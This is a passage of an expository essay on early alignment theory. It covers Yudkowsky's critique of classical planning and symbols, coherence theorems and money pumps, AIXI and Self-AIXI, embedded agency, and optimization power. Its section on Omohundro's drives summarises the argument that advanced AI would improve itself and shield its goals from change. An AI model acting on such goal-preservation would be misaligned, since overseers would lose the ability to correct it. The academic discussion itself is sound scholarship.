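Deliberation is the highest of Yudkowsky's five levels, and thought is just below it. A thought is a structure of concepts that someone puts together on the spot, and it works by changing a mental picture. His standard example is a sentence. Yudkowsky asked his readers to close their eyes and immediately imagine a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid, noticed that its edges looked sharp, and then saw them become rounded, all in under a second. The three-word phrase sets off a great deal of mental work that nobody can observe in themselves.

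New thoughts arise when some processes first suggest possible thoughts and others then pick out the interesting ones. If you see your neighbour's car in the drive on a Tuesday morning, "He's home" comes to mind because it is surprising, and it leads to the question "Why is he home?" That question makes you more likely to notice possible answers, such as a public holiday. Yudkowsky called a question "a thought magnet" and a goal "an action magnet".

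Deliberation is a sequence of such thoughts. Yudkowsky stressed that it can change course, so a mind that finds no answer can put the question aside and try something else. His test case was the sentence "This sentence is false". A rigid reasoning program might loop forever, concluding that the sentence is true, therefore false, therefore true. A deliberating mind would also go round a few times, but it might then notice the repetition and start thinking about it. Today's language models sometimes do this in their traces. Yudkowsky wanted the ability to grow out of lower levels, however, and warned that programmers who wrote it directly as a fixed procedure would fail.

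### The search for subgoals

Yudkowsky based his criticism of planning on that warning. He objected that many classical theories, including Newell's work, treated one mental process as the core of human thought. The process starts with a goal, searches for a belief of the form "X leads to this goal", and makes X the next subgoal. STRIPS did the same when it searched for an operator that could put a box in room R1 and found PUSHTHRU.

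Yudkowsky accepted that people do this, but he did not think it amounted to planning. People also find subgoals by starting from what they are able to do and asking where it would lead. An action that leads to a goal may also not be worth taking. If pushing the box into R1 also knocked over a lamp, STRIPS would push it anyway, because the goal concerned only the box. The search is also practical only because the mind has already built well-organized concepts from experience to search through. Yudkowsky wrote that in many theories finding a subgoal is "the exclamation mark of thought", but he held that a great deal of other thinking has to come first.

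The paper also gives a historical explanation. Inner speech is the part of thinking that people can observe, so AI researchers examined their own mental sentences and based programs on them. Newell and Simon used a more careful version of this approach when they transcribed students thinking aloud. On this view, the transcripts record real thoughts but leave out nearly everything that produces them.

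Yudkowsky still valued planning. He ranked minds by how firmly their models connect with the world, and ranked highest those that can describe a future they want and invent a series of actions that leads there. Working backwards from the goal is the simplest way to do this, and is often unavoidable. A mind with twenty possible actions can imagine trying each one, but a mind that has to type a string of seven lowercase letters has about 8 billion possibilities, and needs a way to work out the letters from the result it wants.

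A writer who wants to write as well as Shakespeare has a harder version of the same problem, since no single keystroke achieves that goal. The writer has to break it into a hierarchy of subgoals, much as a classical planner would, working from intermediate aims such as cutting needless words down to ones specific enough to carry out by typing.

Yudkowsky also defended the classical idea that the total utility of an event is its own value plus the value of everything it leads to, with each consequence multiplied by its probability. He admitted that this looked like another oversimplified definition from old-fashioned AI. So the 2002 design combined expected utility with a planner, using utility to value subgoals and backward reasoning to find them.

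### Whether an AI needs an inner voice

Yudkowsky asked why people turn their thoughts into grammatical sentences even when nobody is listening, and whether an AI would have to do the same.

His answer begins with evolution. Many animals can learn that a signal means food or danger. He suggested that it is much harder to let a signal call up an idea that refers to nothing present, and to keep that idea in mind until something that fits it appears. A person who hears "look out for a red car" can do this easily. Our ancestors may have first acquired this ability because it helped them think, and it then made language possible.

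From then on, thought and language evolved together, and each could borrow from the other. Grammar, for instance, shows which word applies to which, so that "triangular" modifies "light bulb". A brain that has this machinery for speech may start using it to organize private thoughts. Once a few such borrowings had become essential, humans could no longer think properly without an inner voice, even if a better design would not have needed one.

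He considered that the voice might be only a by-product, but he didn't rely on that possibility. Hearing one's own thoughts as sentences might make them easier to remember or examine. People might also understand themselves partly through skills that evolved for understanding what others say.

He concluded that nobody can now separate language from human intelligence, but that someone designing a mind from scratch could. Such an AI could work directly with structures of concepts without putting them into sentences. Its designers would still have to supply, in some other form, everything that human thought gets from language, including a way for the AI to examine its own thoughts. If the programmers wanted to watch it think, they could record the structures and translate them, as with the poor man's flight recorder.

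The condition about borrowed functions is hard to meet, because nobody had a list of what language contributes to human thought, and Yudkowsky offered only a few guesses. His argument supports the claim that a wordless intelligence is possible, but it gives no reason to think one would be easier to build or would come first.

Yudkowsky asked in 2002 whether machines would think in words. He tentatively predicted that real conversation between humans and AIs "might come much later in development". He expected people to try for it as early as possible because it is so attractive, but he thought an AI might eventually learn language as it would learn any other skill. Language models were developed in roughly the opposite order. Developers began with human sentences and got a good deal of general reasoning out of them, without first working out what the sentences contribute.

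### Symbols entered by hand

Yudkowsky's strongest objection to classical AI was to its symbols. Many programs stored knowledge as a semantic network, a set of named items joined by labelled links. The names were usually tokens in the programming language LISP, and a token called HAMBURGER contained only its name. Yudkowsky called these networks "poisonous to AI research". He argued that if someone replaced every name with a random code, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant a hamburger or a chair.

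He attributed this to programmers copying the top level of thought and leaving out the levels underneath. A computer adds two 32-bit numbers by combining their bits according to a few rules. Programmers who did not know these rules might try to enter every sum by hand, which would take about 18 billion billion entries.

Five years later Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a parable, *Artificial Addition*. Its characters can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store facts that experts have typed in, such as "seven plus six equals thirteen", and report an error when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. To do better, the characters propose using more computing power, evolving an adding machine, training neural networks without understanding how they add, or building a machine that understands natural language so that it can learn arithmetic from the Web. None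 of them tries to find out what addition is, and Yudkowsky says such clever ways of getting around one's own ignorance never work.

*Truly Part Of You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) returned to McDermott's complaint about suggestive names. McDermott had advised programmers to replace a name such as STATE-OF-MIND with G1073 and see whether they still admired their program. Yudkowsky wrote, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." He therefore proposed testing any piece of knowledge by asking whether its owner could work it out again after losing it. A calculator that only stores sums fails this test, because someone has to type a lost sum back in.

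Of the four marks of an explicit planner, this criticism applies most strongly to readable contents. A designer who accepted it would give up readable symbols with little regret, because they had never shown what the machine knew.

A reader commenting on the second essay made the good objection that tokens appear in more than one place. A program that has lost "light is waves" but still records that both light and waves produce interference patterns has some chance of recovering the connection. This doesn't help much with three or four facts, but language models have billions of sentences. Each token reaches the model as an arbitrary number, rather like one of McDermott's codes, and the model learns what goes with it from how people have used it.

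A 2023 essay, *the world where llms are possible*, concludes that the parable has aged badly. Developers took two of the approaches it mocked, training neural networks that nobody fully understood on text from the Web, and the result could do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The essay argues that learning from text is a sensible route to intelligence, though a silly one to arithmetic, because language is part of intelligence but not of arithmetic. Some readers replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had been writing about how to understand intelligence, and that a language model explains it no better than a human brain does. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but Yudkowsky had also written that the clever ideas never work, and training neural networks on Web text did work.

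His case against symbols entered by hand has held up much better. Language models learn concepts with complicated internal structure from data, which is roughly what he had asked for. He was wrong about where a machine could get such concepts. In 2002 he expected them to come from something like sight and touch, and the 2007 parable treats learning from text as another way of avoiding the problem.

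The 2023 essay attributes this mistake to a belief that intelligence has a simple core, simpler than language. Yudkowsky may well have believed this in 2007, but in the earlier paper he blamed AI's failures on the search for "a single essence of intelligence" and called the habit physics envy. In 2002 he thought language could come later because of his view of how humans came to have an inner voice.

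## Expected-utility maximizers and AIXI

Yudkowsky's early papers used expected utility to value subgoals inside one particular kind of mind. Later in the 2000s, alignment theorists began to use it to describe almost any advanced AI. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that all self-improving machines would become expected-utility maximizers. Hutter had already described a perfect maximizer, AIXI, with unlimited computing power. Both accounts kept part of the explicit planner. Omohundro expected powerful systems to store their goals, and AIXI searches more thoroughly than any real planner could.

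### Getting utilities from preferences

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the standard formula for the expected utility of an act *a*:

```
EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s_a)
```

Here *s* is a way the world might be, and Cr(s) is the agent's credence in *s*, or its degree of belief from 0 to 1. U(s_a) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in *s*. Σ means the agent adds up the results for every *s*.

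Suppose a machine advises its owner each morning whether to cycle to work or take the bus. A dry ride has a utility of 10, a wet ride has 0, and the bus has 6 in any weather. If there is a 70% chance of staying dry, cycling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than the bus's 6.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed where such numbers could come from. They started with an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They proved that some utility function represents these preferences, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, if and only if the preferences meet four conditions. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists them:

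- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y, if the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
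- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

We can assign the cyclist's soaking a utility of 0 and the dry ride a utility of 10. The bus's utility then depends on what chance of a dry ride, with a soaking otherwise, the cyclist would consider exactly as good as the bus. If the answer is 60%, the bus has a utility of 6. Completeness means that the cyclist can always make the comparison, and continuity ensures that some probability makes the two options equal. Independence means that the gamble can replace the bus inside a more complicated lottery without changing how the cyclist ranks that lottery. The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

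The theorem is about preferences and has no implications for what an agent computes. Thornley points out that it also does not involve any penalty for an agent that breaks the conditions.

### Three machines that give the same advice

Suppose the forecast takes only three values.

| Chance of staying dry | Expected utility of cycling | Expected utility of the bus | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
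| 90% | 9 | 6 | Cycle |
| 70% | 7 | 6 | Cycle |
| 20% | 2 | 6 | Take the bus |

A lookup table needs only the first and last columns. It finds the row that matches the forecast and prints the advice. A tree search has a branch for each way of travelling, which splits again for each kind of weather. It multiplies the utility at the end of each branch by its probability, adds up the results for each way of travelling, and picks the one with the higher total. A system that reasons in words might write, for the third row, "It will probably rain on the way, and a soaking would ruin the morning. The bus is dull but it's dry, so take the bus."

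Only the tree search computes expected utilities, but all three systems are as-if maximizers, because their choices fit a utility function. Those choices fit many utility functions, since any utility for the bus between 2 and 7 would give the same advice on all three mornings. Someone who watched the machines therefore could not work out how much the owner minds the bus.

Bales separates the claim that advanced AI will calculate expected utilities from the weaker claim that it will behave as if it did. He uses the weaker claim because it is enough for his purpose, predicting behaviour, but the difference matters to anyone predicting how an AI will think. A theorist who expects an AI to behave as if it maximized expected utility has not predicted whether it will reason in words, since that expectation would be correct for all three machines.

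### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, which he called drives. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his ten-minute summary, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He said he didn't care whether people built it from neural nets, theorem provers or anything else.

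1. A powerful system will want to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps with its goal for the rest of its existence.
2. A careless improvement could change its goals for good. The system will therefore work out what its goals are and state them explicitly, even if its designers left them buried in an algorithm.
3. A system whose choices don't fit expected utility is open to exploitation. It can lose resources without getting anything that it values in return.
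4. A system that can redesign itself will remove such weaknesses.
5. It will therefore come to act as an expected-utility maximizer, with an explicit utility function that it protects from change.

His example of exploitation is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles and never be better off by its own standards. If it would pay $50 for each move, every circuit costs it $150.

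Markets and natural selection also put agents with such preferences at a disadvantage, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. Omohundro thought that an AI examining its own design would look for every weakness and remove it if doing so didn't take too many resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) therefore calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

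The argument from exploitation supports only the claim about behaviour. A lookup table whose choices never form a cycle is as safe from exploitation as a planner. Omohundro expected a *stored* utility function because the system would need one to keep its later versions pursuing the same goals. So he predicted that one of the four marks of an explicit planner would appear even in machines that started without it. He made this prediction in the middle of the period when alignment theory was supposedly abandoning planners.

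His account also included deliberation. His slides for *Minds Making Minds* (2011) plot how much utility a well-designed machine can achieve against its computing resources. With very few resources, the best design may do the same thing whatever happens. As resources increase, it responds to what it senses, then learns, remembers particular events, deliberates, reasons about its own reasoning and finally improves itself. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, in which the best design also depends on the machine's computing resources. The plot gives reason to expect machines with moderate resources to deliberate, but leaves open whether they would do so in words.

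### Whether minds try to become more rational

*AI prediction case study 5* uses people to test the first part of the argument. If nearly any mind with goals has these drives, people should have them too. But people are not expected-utility maximizers. They rarely try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. The essay suggests financial traders as the closest match, but even they approximate the ideal only at work.

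In his talk, Omohundro had cited the size of the human self-improvement industry, then $8 billion a year, as a sign that self-improvement is a force of nature. Neither piece of evidence is strong. People who buy self-help books cannot edit their brains, and an AI that could edit its own code might make the same improvement with much less effort.

The human case shows that intelligence and goals aren't enough to produce an explicit utility function. A mind also needs to be able to redesign itself and to fear that the new design will want something else. Language models became capable because their developers trained them, not by redesigning themselves, and nobody had to write down what the models wanted before producing the next version.

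### Whether inconsistent agents lose out

Thornley disputes the link between exploitation and expected utility. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems", which they said show that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some way and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. He argues that Omohundro's derivation overlooks both completeness and continuity.

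Most of the dispute concerns completeness. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent such preferences, because the egg and the album would need equal utilities, and the egg with a dollar would then have a higher utility than the album.

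A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Here, the agent starts with the egg and the dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may accept the album in exchange. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg, which leaves it with what it started with minus the dollar.

However, the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. He shows that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which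 trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. He offered a small theorem about an agent that names the price it would pay for any change from one situation to another. If no series of changes can return the agent to its starting situation with less money, its preferences cannot contain cycles. Shah noted that an agent with a price for every change already has complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that an agent can avoid cycles without maximizing expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. *Let's look for coherence theorems* then restated the general claim more precisely and proved it false.

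Bales is less worried about completeness. He suspects the money pump works if the aim is only to model behaviour. An observer who saw Thornley's agent refuse the egg might reasonably conclude that it preferred the album.

Bales also finds a gap in the argument for continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and still pay the full penny if the risk were one in a million or one in a trillion. This looks extravagant, and it violates continuity. But the penny buys a reduction in risk that the agent wants, so the agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss. An AI that assigned infinite badness to some outcome would behave this way, and Bales sees no reason to rule out such an AI.

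### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Even where inconsistency makes an agent exploitable, an advanced AI might not bother to correct it. Bales gives the example of company boards, where majority voting can produce circular preferences even though each member is consistent. This happens if Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Many companies still let their boards vote, despite facing fierce competition.

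One reason may be that money pumps are rare in practice. To use one, somebody has to know about an agent's inconsistency, want to profit from it and have the right goods to trade. Fraudsters usually find it easier to lie, which also works on perfectly consistent agents.

Consistency also takes computation and effort. With a sufficiently detailed picture of the world, no computer can calculate the expected utility of every choice in a reasonable time. Making preferences consistent also takes effort away from more useful work, such as understanding the stock market.

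Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full consistency probably outweigh the benefits, but that an AI might still be nearly consistent in the situations it meets most often. This is closer to Omohundro's view than it sounds, because Omohundro also said that an AI would remove its irrationalities only where the drawbacks of doing so were small enough. They disagree mainly about how large those drawbacks are.

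### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

Shah had raised a more basic objection in 2018, that even if every advanced AI will maximize expected utility, we may be unable to infer anything from this about what it will do. Grace (2021) illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that returns 1 if it does exactly what it in fact does.

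Someone could use the same trick to defend an agent that seems to have been money-pumped. In Bales's example, the agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Someone could say that it values having a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Its preferences are then consistent, and each trade was worth the penny.

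In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agreed that every object maximizes some utility function. He asked when it is a *good idea* to model something as a maximizer, and argued that in those cases its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. For example, someone who knows that a chess program tries to win can predict the result of its game against a beginner without being able to predict a single move. The twitching creature's utility function does not help anyone predict its behaviour, because nobody can write the function down without already knowing every twitch.

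Defenders of Omohundro's argument have also replied that training removes the strange utility functions. If developers reward an AI for finishing a task, they will weed out a version that prefers going round in circles. This is a good reply, but its prediction depends mostly on an added premise about how developers train AI. Shah took a similar position in his exchange with Thornley, saying that we need a separate argument for expecting goal-directed AI and that plausible ones exist.

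### How AIXI chooses

AIXI specifies the agent's utility function and beliefs, which Omohundro left open. Its utility is the total reward it receives, and its beliefs come from a general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

AIXI takes turns with its environment. It sends out an action *a* and gets back a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. On turn *k*, it chooses its action by this formula:

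```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

The formula is easiest to follow from the right-hand end.

- Each *q* is a computer program that might describe the entire environment. It takes in actions and gives out percepts. The last sum covers only the programs whose output matches everything that AIXI has seen so far, together with the future that it is considering.
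- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. Every extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI gives more credence to simpler worlds.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from the present turn to the last turn that counts, *m*.
- The Σ over each percept takes a weighted sum of what the environment might do next. The max over each action assumes that AIXI will then make its best move. The two alternate until turn *m*.
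- The argmax at the front picks out the action that starts the best of these futures.

Shannon's ideal chess method has a similar alternating structure, with an opponent's replies in place of percepts. Unlike Shannon's player, who knows the rules of chess, AIXI has to infer the rules of its world from experience.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, use a shorter notation. They combine all the weighted environments into one mixture, ξ, and AIXI picks the action with the highest value in it. They also give later rewards less weight instead of stopping at turn *m*. In their account, AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all the environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The score depends only on the rewards an agent earns, not on how it chooses its actions.

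### Two pulls of a lever

Suppose AIXI has a machine with two levers and may pull twice. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only two programs fit what it has seen. One is 2 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−2) = 1/4. The other is 3 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−3) = 1/8. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3/8, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

| | World described by the 2-bit program | World described by the 3-bit program |
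| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Reward for the left lever | 5 | 5 |
| Reward for the right lever | 0 | 12 |

On a single pull, the left lever is better because it always gives 5, while the right one gives 12 × 1/3 = 4 on average.

When AIXI has two pulls, it works out the second before choosing the first. If it starts with the left lever, it gets 5 and learns nothing, because that lever gives the same reward in both worlds. The left lever is then still the better choice for the second pull, and the total is 10.

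If AIXI starts with the right lever, the reward shows which world it is in. A reward of 0 eliminates the 3-bit program, so AIXI switches to the left lever and ends with 0 + 5 = 5. A reward of 12 eliminates the 2-bit program, so AIXI pulls the right lever again and ends with 24. The expected total is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 24 = 11.33, which is more than 10, so AIXI pulls the right lever first.

AIXI has chosen to experiment, although nobody gave it a rule about experiments or a goal of finding out which world it is in. The choice also depends on AIXI being able to react to the first result. If it had to commit to two pulls in advance, left twice would be best, bringing 10, while right twice would bring only 8. AIXI compares branching plans, such as "right, then whichever lever has turned out to be better", whereas a STRIPS plan is a single list of steps, such as "left, left".

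### AIXI and the four marks

AIXI clearly has one mark of an explicit planner, the step-by-step search. Catt and colleagues call its method of finding a policy pure planning. The other marks fit it less well. It has a goal in the sense that its formula adds up rewards, but the environment determines what earns a reward, so AIXI contains no goal statement like INROOM(BOX1, R1). It also has no lasting plan, because it recomputes everything from the beginning after each percept, which Catt and colleagues consider wasteful. People can read the formula, but AIXI's beliefs about its world are an infinite collection of weighted binary programs.

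It also has no subgoals. If subgoals are cached intermediate results, as Yudkowsky held in 2001, an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need them, because it can redo any calculation.

AIXI also doesn't need a written scratchpad, which helps a language model get around the limit on how much it can compute for each token, because AIXI has no such limit. It might still produce sentences if its actions included printing text and the environment rewarded it for doing so. But it would choose those sentences as actions to earn reward, after finishing its reasoning and before printing the first word.

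### AIXItl, a version that a computer could run

No computer can run AIXI, partly because no general method can determine which of the infinitely many programs it considers will ever produce an output. Hutter also described AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle because it limits the programs' running time (*t*) and length (*l*).

AIXItl chooses actions by consulting other decision-making programs rather than calculating the best action from scratch. It considers all such programs of up to *l* bits, and each must estimate how much reward it will earn whenever it recommends an action. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs it has proved never overestimate their reward. On each turn, it runs each remaining program for at most *t* steps and follows the one with the highest estimate.

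Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits whose estimates have a sufficiently short proof. AIXItl takes about *t* × 2^l steps per turn. Even a modest *l* of 1,000 bits allows around 10³⁰¹ programs, so AIXItl is computable but impractical to run.

AIXItl searches through programs, but its definition doesn't specify how those programs work. The winning program could contain a classical planner, be a lookup table that fits into *l* bits, or write notes to itself in English and read them on the next turn. Limits on time and length can make it useful for a program to save intermediate results, which is never useful for AIXI. But the definition treats each candidate as a black box with an action, an estimate and a proof attached, so a theorist could study AIXItl without asking what the notes might look like.

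### Self-AIXI, a version that predicts its own behaviour

Catt and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, which replaces most of AIXI's planning with learning. They drew on programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which searches for good moves and then trains a network to predict the moves it found. The network retains some of what earlier searches found, so the program doesn't have to start afresh each time.

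AIXI values an action by assuming that it will make the best possible choices afterwards, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will actually do. To make this prediction, Self-AIXI uses a second weighted mixture, over possible policies, and updates the weights as it observes its own actions. It then looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest predicted value.

The two levers show the difference. Suppose Self-AIXI plays the game repeatedly, with a fresh machine each time, and at first predicts that its second pull will be random, with each lever equally likely. Starting with the left lever is then worth 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. Starting with the right lever is worth only 8.5, because Self-AIXI expects to make good use of what it learns only half the time, so it pulls the left lever. If it came to predict that it would use the information properly, starting with the right lever would be worth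 11.33, as it is for AIXI, and it would do that instead.

But an agent that always pulls the left lever first may never see what it does after pulling the right one, so its predictions of its own later actions could stay poor. The proof that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's therefore assumes, roughly, that the agent doesn't fall much further short of AIXI after actions it seldom takes than after its usual ones. Catt and colleagues expect this to hold except in exotic cases, but they haven't proved it. They also built practical approximations of both agents and compared them in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

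Self-AIXI can approach the performance of AIXI, an idealized exhaustive planner, while looking only one step ahead. It still computes the value of each action, but it doesn't build the tree of future choices that AIXI searches. Very capable behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of internal planning.

### When the agent is part of its world

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives percepts from it, but its computation happens outside that environment. Each of its candidate worlds is a computable program, and AIXI is uncomputable, so none of those worlds can contain it. A robot built on this model would have trouble understanding that an anvil falling on its processor would stop its thinking. Researchers at MIRI later treated this as one of several problems of "embedded agency".

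The complaint that AIXI fails as an embedded agent became standard in alignment theory before anybody had proved much about it. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found no solid formal proof of this failure and investigated the question with Hutter. They found both positive and negative results, which follow fairly easily from an older paper, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*.

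That paper considers a sequence in which only some parts follow a pattern. An agent that predicts its whole history, including its own actions, faces a similar problem, because the world may respond to its actions in a regular way even if no computable rule generates the actions. The paper shows that one version of Solomonoff's method can still learn the regular part, while a slightly different version can miss even very simple patterns. Whether AIXI can cope with being in its own world thus depends on mathematical details missing from the informal argument about anvils.

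*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent instead. Its agents, like Self-AIXI, predict their own actions as well as their percepts. They go further by assigning probabilities to whole universes that include the agent, so an agent's actions can count as evidence about the rest of the world.

This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate, without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that regards its choice as separate from its copy's will defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. But an embedded agent that is 90% sure the copy will do the same as it does will cooperate, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating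 and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting.

This requires each agent to be able to consider a universe that contains the other, which ordinary AIXI cannot do. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random.

They suggest that their agents are a good theoretical model for AI agents built on today's large pretrained models, which also predict both their own actions and their observations. In that respect the newer theory is much closer to a language model than AIXI was. But these ideal agents rely on a reflective oracle, which no real computer can supply, so like AIXI they don't need to write out intermediate reasoning.

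## Optimization power and the optimizer as a search process

AIXI has beliefs, rewards and a rule for choosing. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the strength of a mind, or of anything that acts like one, without using any of these. His measure, which he called optimization power, requires only a set of possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and the outcome that occurred. About ten years later, alignment researchers began to put internal search back into their definitions.

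### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, took a Toyota Corolla as an example. It contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and nearly every other arrangement of them would not be a car, so the process that produced it hit a very small target. To find out how small, count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, according to the preferences of the process in question. Then compare that number with the number of all possible outcomes:

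```
power in bits = log2(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)
```

Each additional bit of optimization power halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose every route through a cave has ten forks, each with a left and a right passage, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 places to end up. Four of them are on the surface and the rest are dead ends. Someone who wants to get out and does so has achieved one of the 4 best outcomes out of 1,024. Since 1,024 / 4 = 256 = 2⁸, the optimization power is 8 bits. Ending up in a dead end scores 0 bits, because all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good.

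Three animals get out of the cave:

- A mouse turns left or right at random and is lucky.
- A beetle has an evolved reflex to walk towards moving air, and at every fork the draught comes from the right passage.
- A human caver studies a map, writes down ten turns and follows them.

The mouse, the beetle and the caver each score 8 bits. The mouse's score is the easiest to correct. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to improve the measure, defines an action's power as the average score of the outcomes it might lead to. The mouse's random turns reach the surface only once in 256 attempts, so they average 8 / 256, or about 0.03 bits. But if the beetle and the caver always get out, both still average 8 bits, although only the caver has a plan.

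Yudkowsky wanted the measure to be this broad. He used the term "optimization processes" to include natural selection. He also thought the idea was enough for discussing AI's largest benefits and dangers, since a machine could wipe out humanity whether or not its workings count as real intelligence.

In a second essay from 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he also applied the measure to plans. A plan is highly optimized if very few possible plans have expected utility at least as high. A theorist can then rate the caver's ten turns, but the rating still doesn't depend on how the caver found them.

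### Predicting the result but not the steps

Yudkowsky thought it worth calling something an optimizer only if that helps us predict it better than a mechanical description would. A coin that always lands heads produces a very improbable series of results, but there is no reason to add that it wants to land heads. The label helps when we can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it. People playing against Deep Blue could expect to lose without knowing which moves would beat them, but we usually can't predict where billiard balls will stop without working out all their collisions.

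The condition depends on what the observer knows. An observer who has watched the beetle escape from many caves, but knows nothing about draughts, can predict only that it will escape again. Once they know about the reflex and have measured the draughts, they can predict every turn without mentioning a goal. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence and said that a powerful enough mind might predict people the same way, by treating their brains as moving parts.

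Optimization power is most useful to people who can't predict a system's steps. Like expected utility, it leaves open whether an AI will deliberate in words.

We can sometimes predict what kind of steps a machine will take, even when we can't predict the steps themselves. Deep Blue's opponents couldn't predict its moves, but its engineers knew that it would find them by searching through positions. We can likewise expect a language model to write out its working in English without being able to predict its exact sentences. But such predictions require knowing something about how the machine is built, and Yudkowsky designed his measure to work without that knowledge.

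### Outcomes, power and effort

The score depends heavily on how we divide up the outcomes. If we count only "out" and "trapped", the beetle's escape scores 1 bit, because it is the better of two outcomes. If explorers find another 1,024 dead ends behind a wall, the same walk scores 9 bits, because only 4 of the 2,048 places are on the surface.

One remedy is to weight the outcomes by how likely they would be without an optimizer. If the floor slopes so that a loose stone has a 50% chance of rolling out, escaping counts as only 1 bit of optimization, however many dead ends there are. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replied that finding those default probabilities is nearly the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but a theorist has to understand why before assigning the probabilities, and the measure was supposed to provide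 that understanding.

The measure also uses only a ranking, so it does not reflect whether the best outcome is slightly or vastly better than the next. The review tried to fix this by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible one, but adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could then make the score arbitrarily low. The review did not find a satisfactory replacement.

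Another objection is that the measure ignores effort. One of the first readers of *Optimization* pointed out that if time and resources don't count, the best method is usually to try everything. A robot that explores all 1,024 routes before choosing one gets the same 8 bits as a caver who needs one attempt. In an example from the comments on the 2023 review, a person has two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first has far more optimization power.

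Yudkowsky had already drawn part of this distinction. He defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization and suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. By that standard, evolution is stupid compared with human engineers, even though the engineers can't yet build a butterfly. When a reader of the second essay raised the difficulty of different search problems, Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to measure effort, because a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. A later comment on that essay describes power as what an outside observer sees and effort as dependent on the search method.

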